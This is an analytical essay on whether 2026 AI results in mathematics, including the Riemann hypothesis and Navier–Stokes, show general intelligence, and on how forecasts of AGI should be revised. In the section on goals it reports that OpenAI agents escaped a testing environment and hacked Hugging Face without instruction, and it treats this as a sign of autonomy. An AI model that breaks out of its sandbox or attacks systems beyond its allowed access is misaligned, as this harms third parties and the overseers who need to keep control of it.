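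## Deciding whether solved problems amount to general intelligence

By late November 2026 a mathematician and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model had apparently settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Even if he is right, that is a claim about mathematics. An argument from there to AGI needs four premises:

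1. An AI system solved a problem that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve.
2. It did so mainly through its own ability.
3. The problem was harder than almost all other intellectual work.
4. Anything that can do harder intellectual work can also do easier intellectual work.

If all four are true, the system can do almost all intellectual work, and most definitions would count it as an AGI.

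### Testing the premises

People had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and the Lean checks leave little doubt that Alpöge and Claude succeeded. It is less clear how much the proof shows about Claude's own ability, because Alpöge supplied the approach. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the result can't mean AGI has arrived, because then "you wouldn't have needed the human mathematician to guide the whole process".

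Needing expert guidance doesn't rule out general intelligence. Doctoral students need a supervisor's guidance, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Alpöge's role is a reason to doubt that Claude surpasses the best mathematicians, but an AGI doesn't have to. Other results needed less expert help. OpenAI says its agents found the mathematics for Navier–Stokes themselves. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old school student produced solutions to several conjectures by running AI software from her laptop, though it adds that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies.

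The claim that the Riemann hypothesis was harder than almost all other intellectual work is true if "harder" means harder for people. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang told his readers that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem" by comparison. That may be fair to the physics, but the bomb also took factories, experiments and a vast organisation. Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for a machine, and vice versa. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is slow for a person and trivial for a computer. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving an old conjecture about networks, but the model scored 7.8% on games that untrained people can learn.

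The argument depends most on the idea that a system able to do harder work can also do easier work. This rule comes from experience with people, and it works well for them because their mental abilities tend to go together. Someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone could surely learn to fill in a tax return. The rule may not hold for machines. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point about inferring intelligence from behaviour. A quick look in a grocery store is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be enough if many people had spent years making imitation fruit.

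Doing what no human can is not sufficient for general intelligence, because machines have often done so without having it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures that no human could work out.

Solving a famous open problem isn't necessary for general intelligence either. People are the standard for general intelligence, yet almost nobody has ever solved such a problem, and no person could do most of what AI systems did in 2026. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him that AI can't be truly creative because no AI has independently posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. It is too strict as a test of human-level ability, since all but a handful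 of humans would fail it.

Solved problems do weaken one common objection to AGI, that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on new problems. Claude had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, and by Alpöge's account it supplied steps he had not found. The prediction that such models must fail was therefore wrong, at least in mathematics.

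### Wang's argument from difficulty

Wang supports his view with a history of AI since December 2024, which Business Today summarises. That month OpenAI's o3 model began to excel at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for teenagers. Wang thinks the exam's hardest problems demand more raw intelligence than everyday engineering, coding or business. He argues that for such work the models lacked knowledge of each field, context and the ability to carry out long tasks with software. Developers spent the next two years filling these gaps, and TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Wang now considers coding "nearly solved".

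He believes the Riemann proof has put AI in the same position on the hardest problems in nearly every academic field. In his view, the models are intelligent enough and need only know-how, connections to the right tools and data, and experiments. He extends this to AI research, which he considers less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, and concludes that the models will be able to automate all of it.

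A brilliant graduate on her first day at a hospital doesn't know its procedures and can't open its records. She can't do the job, but nobody would blame a lack of intelligence. Likewise, if Claude fails at a company's accounts only because it has never seen how the company keeps them, we learn little about how intelligent it is.

But Wang can explain any failure this way. According to OpenAI figures that the AGI Society lists, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, but few programmers would find the command line harder than research mathematics. Wang could reply that Astra lacks know-how, and the scores wouldn't show that he was wrong.

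Seeing who fills the gap would be more informative. The graduate will learn most of what she needs within months, from colleagues and her own mistakes. In Wang's history, developers filled the gaps by improving the models over two years. A system that needs its developers to prepare it for each new field lacks an ability that ordinary employees have and that many definitions of AGI include. Someone could test for that ability by giving a model a job's documents and several weeks of feedback, with no further training by its developer, and comparing its progress with a new employee's.

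The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is some evidence against Wang. Agents attempted two open-ended questions in AI research. They had the literature, computing power and money to spare, but they dropped good ideas after weak experiments, and one drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failures. These look more like errors of judgement than missing know-how. But the models were older than the one that worked on the Riemann proof, so the newest models might not make the same mistakes.

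### The case from ordinary human standards

In February 2026, months before the Riemann proof, the journal *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They argue that current language models have general intelligence, without relying on any ability that humans lack.

They start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They deny that there is a "bright line" test, but think that people can recognise clear cases without one. We also judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want the same for machines. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence:

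- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have reached the first two levels. In the 2025 Turing test run by researchers at their university, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't require the superhuman level, because few people reach it. The Riemann proof might now count towards that level, but it adds little support to their conclusion, which didn't depend on it.

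They also answer the usual objections:

| Objection | Answer by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Language models confidently state things that are false | People have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently too |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his intelligence was undiminished |
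| They don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked |
| They have no model of the world | A system has one if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different |

Some of the answers are better than others. Hawking shows that someone can be highly intelligent while barely able to move. But Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues defined AGI by what humans can do and then called it biased to expect a human ability such as controlling a body. He writes that a disembodied alien could be intelligent without being an AGI in their sense. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes the essay for shifting from general intelligence to AGI. A definition that openly leaves out physical tasks, as many do, avoids Story's objection.

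The chess comparison works only for a skill someone has already learned. A general intelligence also has to handle new tasks, so how fast it learns matters. A person who needs ten years to learn each new job will master only four or five in a working life.

The answer about goals is now partly out of date. Chen and colleagues accepted that models act only when a user sets them a task. Will Conner, also commenting on the essay, thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Information Age mentions that OpenAI's agents have since escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody had given them that goal, although they were still working on an evaluation that people had started. This suggests that agents can already set intermediate goals, which is part of what Conner thinks general intelligence may require.

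*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an older Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, compares today's flawed language models to ENIAC. That 1945 machine was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could follow instructions that repeat steps and choose between them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect later generations to see the first language models in the same way, as general despite their flaws. The analogy assumes that the models only need more of what they already have. This was true of ENIAC, whose kinds of instruction are enough, given sufficient time and storage, for any computation a modern computer can do. Nobody has shown anything comparable for language models, and they might need a new design to learn on the job.

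Chen and colleagues show that AGI doesn't have to be perfect, have a body or make historic discoveries. Their evidence that the models can do "almost all" human cognitive tasks is weaker, because conversations, olympiads and exam problems are a small selection of those tasks, and most of them are short. Later tests of paid work included longer tasks, and agents still failed most of them.

### Musk, LeCun and the teenage driver

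LeCun answered Musk's 22 November declaration within hours, according to El Cronista. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he contrasted a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the "billions of hours of training data" available to Musk and concluded, "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

LeCun's examples from driving and robotics are evidence against Musk's claim only if superintelligence includes physical skills. Musk never said whether it does, and the term usually means exceeding people at intellectual work. The comparison of practice times matters under more definitions because it concerns how quickly a system can learn.

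Users on X made three replies, each partly right:

- **"Technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training."** A new driver already knows how people move and what a red light means. But a language model also begins with enormous training, so a fair test would count the extra practice that each needs. Astra did well on such a test with ARC-AGI-3's small games, but they don't show how much practice it would need to drive.
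- **Superhuman self-driving cars already carry passengers.** Waymo's driverless taxis do, but they are specialised systems and work only in the areas the company serves.
- **LeCun sounds like people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".** Examples of failure do go out of date quickly, and a sceptic should check them against the latest models. Still, fixing many old failures doesn't show that no important ones are left.

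LeCun's argument about driving and robotics is a good one against the claim that AI exceeds people at everything, but it is much weaker against AGI defined as human-level work at a computer, which includes neither.

### Marcus on reliability

Marcus calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says AI still isn't trustworthy enough for many uses. He thinks the proof depended on resources that other fields lack, especially Lean and the more than two million lines of mathematics in Mathlib. He quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better" or work out a company's tax.

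Lean checked Claude's proof, so the result is reliable even if Claude isn't. Someone who asks Claude to negotiate a contract has no comparable check and may discover a mistake only after signing. The proof is therefore weak evidence that Claude would be dependable in work without such a check.

Chen and colleagues would reply that people make mistakes too, and they are right that occasional errors don't rule out general intelligence. But nikolasdi, a commenter on Daily Nous, believes a language model's errors are unpredictable, which may make them different from human errors. A philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky, so a colleague can plan around them. Measuring how well people and models predict their own mistakes on the same questions would settle this better than pointing out that both make mistakes.

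Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, which he calls "brute force" applied "in a special-purpose way". The comparison is unfair to Claude in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software, design proteins and complete some freelance projects. Those results are evidence of generality, but they come from other tests, so Marcus can still be right that the proof adds little to that evidence.

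His remark that the proof hardly moved Anthropic's share price is irrelevant, because investors care about profit and, as Chen and colleagues argue, profitability is at most a result of general intelligence.

### Walsh on breadth, and the reply that people are uneven too

Toby Walsh told Information Age he would "be amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. But no individual human has all of them, which is why Chen and colleagues reject universal mastery as a standard. A surgeon, for example, may be unable to write a poem or follow a proof.

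The reply doesn't fully answer Walsh, who expects Astra to fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. People are mostly weak at things that many other people can't do either. If a system can prove theorems but can't keep track of what it learned yesterday, its abilities are uneven in a way that few people's are.

David Duffy, commenting on the *Nature* essay, compares language models to patients with neurological disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which can leave people unable to form lasting new memories. He doesn't think such a disorder means someone lacks general intelligence, and most people would agree. But a patient with severe memory loss couldn't hold most jobs. A machine with the same weakness might be intelligent in the everyday sense and still fail the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is based on work, or score zero for memory storage under the definition by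 Hendrycks and colleagues.

An uneven system can therefore be an AGI if the chosen definition doesn't require the abilities it lacks. Walsh's objection is still a prediction, but people who say AGI has been achieved haven't shown that any system can do the full range either.

### Adding up the achievements of different systems

Public arguments often treat "AI" as a single candidate for AGI. The achievements belong to several systems:

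| Achievement | System |
|---|---|
| Claimed proof of the cycle double cover conjecture | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Navier–Stokes | An unreleased OpenAI model, running as thousands of agents |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Claude, guided by Alpöge |
| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter |
| 41.3% of freelance projects | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Prediction of protein structures | AlphaFold2 |

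The AGI Society's warning about Astra and the Navier–Stokes result applies to the whole list. TechSpot noted in September that Astra trailed Claude in some areas. Astra nearly mastered the unfamiliar games but scored only 20.8% on freelance projects, about half of Fable 5.2's rate.

A company could put several models behind one interface that sends each task to the most suitable one. It would be fair to treat the combination as a single system and judge it by everything it could do. But testers would have to run the whole combination, because it might choose the wrong model or lose information between models. Building one from the systems in the table would require cooperation between rivals, since they belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

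Considering several systems together is reasonable when the question is what AI as a technology can do, but someone who says that AGI exists has to name one system.

### What each definition says about the current record

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team proposed another way to judge the claim. The team included Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI. According to Fortune (2026), it lists ten faculties it considers essential, including perception, memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and recommends testing a system on all of them. Mathematical proofs draw on only some of these faculties and provide almost no evidence of social cognition, for example.

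The table applies this proposal and the other main definitions to what systems had done by the end of November 2026. "Untested" means the available results don't show whether any system meets the definition, so one might already do so. None of the verdicts depends on a system having solved an open problem. The definitions that systems have met concern conversation, short tasks or a low level of skill, and those they have not met mostly concern sustained work, learning or breadth.

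| Definition or test | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, five-minute version | Met | People chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time |
| Levels of evidence in the *Nature* essay | Met, according to Chen and colleagues | Models converse well and solve expert problems in several fields |
| "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", the essay's starting definition | Untested | Nobody has tested one system on anything like the full range |
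| Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, Emerging AGI | Met | Morris and colleagues already gave ChatGPT this rating in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, Competent AGI | Untested | The scale doesn't specify the tasks on which to compare a system with the median skilled adult |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Untested | A verdict needs results for one system on all ten |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult | Not met by GPT-5; untested for newer models | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage |
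| Chollet's efficient learning | Met for short games; untested elsewhere | Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
| OpenAI's charter | Not met | The best agent equalled freelancers on only 41.3% of computer-based projects, and the charter also covers physical work |
| Mollick's expert at a computer | Not met | Mollick himself calls Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI |
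| Huang's billion-dollar business | Untested | Huang described an imagined business, not one that an agent had built |
| Metaculus's checklist | Untested | One system must pass every part, including the assembly of a model car |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not met so far | The evidence falls well short of eight tasks, with the deadline at the end of 2027 |
| Coffee test | Untested | It needs a robot to make coffee in a stranger's home, and the AGI Society found no result for Astra |
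| Superintelligence | Not met | The best agents still do worse than ordinary freelancers on most projects |

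## Judging whether AGI is closer than commonly assumed

No system has met the stricter definitions of AGI. Well-known 2026 forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2028 to 2050, but much of that spread comes from forecasters answering different questions.

### What the usual dates refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest date for AGI, with a median forecast of 2050 from AI experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has reported 2042. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

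| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats leading professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| AI Impacts' survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes a long checklist that includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
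| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a shorter checklist that includes a school mathematics exam and an old video game | August 2028 |

The institute's definition is demanding. In every occupation, the system must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of colleagues, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Astra's official ARC-AGI-3 run with the Standard harness cost about 36 times the basic pay of ARC Prize's human players, so even a very able system could fail on price. The requirement to cover every occupation matters most. If AI overtook professionals in 99 occupations by 2030 and in the last one by 2050, the definition would be met only in 2050.

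The median of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057. These overall figures are approximate because each of the experts' figures is the median of many separate answers, but they mean that 2050 understates how far away the experts thought AGI was.

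They were also predicting what their colleagues would agree on, and agreement could come years after a system exists, as the current dispute suggests. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising an earlier report after critics pointed out an error involving this kind of question.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift AGI forecasts by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 when asked about machines that could do every task, but 2116 when asked about machines that could do every occupation. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two dates should have been close. At least one of them must be a poor guide to what researchers expect.

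Metaculus has other problems. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that Metaculus's definition of general AI is both too strict and too lax. The robotics requirement could delay the date until after AI can do most remote jobs, but nothing in the checklist tests long projects or new scientific ideas. 80,000 Hours also thinks Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI, who may expect general AI sooner than others do.

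### Revisions since the Riemann proof

The institute questioned its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before AI solved the unit distance problem and before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis results. The panel's predicted dates for AGI, like the July figures from Metaculus, therefore show what people assumed before the results that now lead others to say AGI is close. Repeating the survey with the same wording would be the best way to find out how much those results changed expert opinion.

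Until then, the clearest revision comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, according to *Гипотеза Римана*. Legg has thought about the question for longer than almost anyone, but he works for a company that is trying to build AGI. His definition may also be much easier to meet than the institute's.

Some informal expectations are more dramatic. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Aaronson, a computer scientist who writes a widely read blog, described telling his wife that many of the smartest people he knows expect AI to begin improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. He named none of them, and friends in the same field can easily talk one another into the same opinion.

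### Forecasts that progress overtook

The Riemann hypothesis is the most striking case. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast put a proof at about 2035, down from the 2040s in July, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the forecast. He adds that many forecasters don't update their entries, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

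New forecasts could be wrong too. When someone asked a Claude model how likely a proof was within 40 days, it gave a probability of 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later identified its biggest mistake as failing to treat the question itself as a clue that a proof might already exist.

Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician, lost $200 to Matt Schwartz over the same problem. In December 2024 Schwartz bet him at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Even odds are attractive to anyone who puts the chance below 50%, so the bet doesn't show whether Litt thought it was 1% or 40%. In a later interview, Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt*, he discussed his prediction that AI might resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year. He meant ones that somebody had stated in print and preferably spent a few hours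 on, a much lower standard than the Riemann hypothesis.

Terence Tao said more about what a proof would need than about when it would come. In March he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians were "pretty sure" it required either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI. They may be right, since Alpöge says his proof combines two very different ideas. Patel titled the last part of the interview, published as *Terence Tao*, "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer", and a mathematician working with Claude also fits that description.

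By contrast, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, judged in the summer that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Within months, an experienced academic mathematician wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him. Alpöge still supplied the approach, so Schneier was partly right, but "nowhere near" now overstates the gap.

Forecasters have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and specialists in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

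The 2026 panel did little better on METR's time horizons. When the survey opened, the longest task any model could complete with 80% success took a person about 1.5 hours. The panel's experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth the panel had expected over eight months had already happened. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. That looks late given the working-week tasks in METR's November update, although those reports don't give an 80% figure.

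### Why a list of surprises can mislead

People remember the forecasts that failed badly, and the institute chose the olympiad result as an especially surprising one. A fair assessment would count, across every forecast in a tournament, how often events came sooner than expected and how often later. A list of surprises alone, like a company's list of solved problems, shows only selected cases.

A successful prediction can mislead in the same way. In July a social media user called Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is solved on 21 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities did certify the proof on that date. But in the same story Gödel's theorems are overturned the following February, and somebody announces that scale is a dimension of space. With so many people posting dates, one of them was likely to be right by luck.

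Many older forecasts erred in the other direction. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. More recently, Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and July 2026, while models were improving quickly. This may be partly because one system has to pass every item on the question's checklist and somebody has to run the tests, which companies have little reason to do for an old video game. Even so, the shift is evidence against the idea that forecasters are always too cautious.

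In April 2025, AI Futures published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The group has since found that real progress is slower than in the scenario. This counts against the most aggressive forecasts, but it hardly supports a forecast of 2050. At two-thirds of the scenario's speed, an event placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would take 45 months and happen in January 2029.

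The direction of past revisions is more informative than any single miss. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition. In 2026 the institute's superforecasters gave roughly 40% by 2047, after allowing for the 80% condition. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose. The institute also asked 264 experts and superforecasters to repeat a forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 10, the highest level, is for events like the rise of humans. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

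Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. If someone who predicts AGI in 2050 fully expects to say 2045 next year and 2040 the year after, their real forecast is already earlier than 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, made this point in December 2024. He told readers to imagine how they would feel if AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way now, because the news was coming eventually.

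### How far one surprise should move a reader

Suppose a cautious forecaster gave an event a 5% chance and a bold one gave it 30%. If the event happens, the outcome favours the bold forecaster by 30 to 5, or 6 to 1. A reader who had trusted both equally should now give the bold forecaster a weight of 6/7, or 86%. A reader who had trusted the cautious forecaster nine times as much should still prefer that forecaster, but only by 9 to 6.

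To see what this does to a forecast of AGI, suppose the cautious forecaster also gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and the bold one 50%:

| Reader's starting view | Chance of AGI by 2035 before the event | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts both equally | 30% | 44% |
| Trusts the cautious forecaster nine times as much | 14% | 26% |

These are large changes, but neither reader should conclude that AGI is certain or even probable.

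If the event doesn't happen, the cautious forecaster gains slightly, because they gave that outcome 95% and the bold one gave it 70%, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. It would take about six separate failures like this to cancel one success. Each failure seems too minor to mention, but someone who counts the surprises and ignores the failures will end up trusting the bold forecaster too much.

Surprises that have a common cause shouldn't count as separate evidence either. In October an OpenAI model had proved that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from Riemann's line. Aaronson says that result already had most of the consequences for number theory. A reader who revised their estimate of how close AGI is a lot in October had less reason to revise it again in November. Zvi makes the same point about people who had expected a proof in 2026, and says he felt only "a small lurch" because earlier results had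 already changed his mind.

The same arithmetic shows how strongly other people reacted. Legg's move from 50% to 65% raises the odds from even to about 1.9 to 1, so he treated the autumn's results as fairly weak evidence about AGI. A real-money market on whether someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week, which multiplies the odds by more than 19. It makes sense for a mathematical result to move a mathematical forecast much further than an AGI forecast. Mowshowitz still considers the market's jump an overreaction, partly because 5% had been too low.

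### From mathematics to other work

The 6-to-1 calculation assumes that whoever was right about the proof is also more likely to be right about AGI. That is plausible if both forecasts came from one view of how fast AI in general improves, but much less so if the bold forecaster simply knew more about automated mathematics. A reader who began at 30% and thought these explanations equally likely should end up at about 37% instead of 44%.

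After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Timothy Gowers told Mint in *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* that he would guess a model capable of that result "will be capable of doing lots of other things". Tao gives a specific case in Prospect's *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, comparing breaking into a secure server to solving a hard mathematical problem. He fears a major failure of the internet or the banks within about a year. Computer security resembles mathematics in that an attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked.

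Much professional work gives no such signal. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, told the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT that mathematics is easy for AI because you can show a computer exactly what the goal is, but nobody can do that for a beautiful poem. Even in science the signal can be wrong for a long time. Patel points out that Copernicus's model of the planets, with its circular orbits, predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older one. A system that kept whichever theory predicted best would have rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

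Economic forecasting adds a different obstacle. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* points out that people change their behaviour when they see a forecast, whereas prime numbers are unaffected by predictions. If a central bank predicts lasting inflation, for example, lenders may tighten credit before the bank acts. This is a sound reason to doubt that any intelligence could predict an economy precisely. But human economists can't do it either, so a system wouldn't have to do it to count as AGI.

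How much a new result should change a forecast for AGI depends on how the forecast defines AGI. The Riemann proof is fairly strong evidence that AI will soon do other difficult work with a clear test of success. But the institute's date depends on the last occupation that AI learns to do, and success in the field that suits AI best is weak evidence about the one that suits it least. Someone who adopted 2050 in the spring still has good reason to choose an earlier year, because the panel underestimated progress on the benchmark it forecast and answered before the main results of 2026. Nothing in the record justifies simply replacing 2050 with 2028, which is the date for a much easier test.

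### Whether AI will speed up AI research

Progress in mathematics could bring AGI closer even if the skill doesn't carry over to law or nursing, provided it carries over to AI research. Better systems might then do the research that makes AI good at everything else, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky believes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but could be enriched further on the same production line. In answer to the suspicion that AI companies merely pick famous problems that happen to suit their models, he says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as the warning sign to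 watch for.

Alexandr Wang reaches a similar conclusion but argues from how difficult tasks are. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he expects models to become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves". Yudkowsky's argument is better because it doesn't assume that what is hard for people is also hard for machines.

The argument's weak point is its claim that AI research is testable. Some of it is, such as speeding up the training of a small model. It is much harder to measure whether a change makes a model more capable in general, because that requires good tests of general ability, and the models METR tried couldn't design useful ones. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested also made poor choices about which ideas to pursue.

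Untested parts of the work would also limit how much AI speeds up a project. Suppose AI does 80% of a research project ten times faster, and the other 20%, such as waiting for a large training run, takes as long as before. A 100-day project would then take 28 days, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

Whether the process feeds on itself depends on a race between two effects. Better AI makes research faster, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first doubling of some ability takes 12 months:

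| What happens to each later doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| It takes 20% less time than the one before | 40 months | 60 months |
| It takes the same time | 60 months | No limit |
| It takes 20% more time than the one before | 89 months | No limit |

In the top row, progress would explode within five years unless something like a shortage of chips or electricity stopped it. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does useful research throughout. Evidence that AI helps with AI research is therefore not enough to show that AGI is near.

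Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools "is as old as the flint and iron age". Compilers, for example, help people write better compilers, and they never caused runaway improvement. He accepts that AI is slowly becoming the main source of its own improvements. His comparison may not hold once that happens, because people still chose what to try next when they improved compilers. In the same article, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, warns against trusting the feeling that a critical moment has come, because an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it.

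The available measurements show that AI is becoming more useful to AI researchers, but they don't show which row of the table is correct. By OpenAI's own estimates, its agents finish far more research tasks than they did in March but are still weak at some of the coding. Naam's objection to clean tasks also applies here, since a lab needs messy tasks done too. To decide between the rows, we would need to measure the time between equally large improvements on a fixed and varied set of tests. If that time keeps shrinking while the supply of chips and researchers grows no faster than before, AI is probably speeding up its own development.
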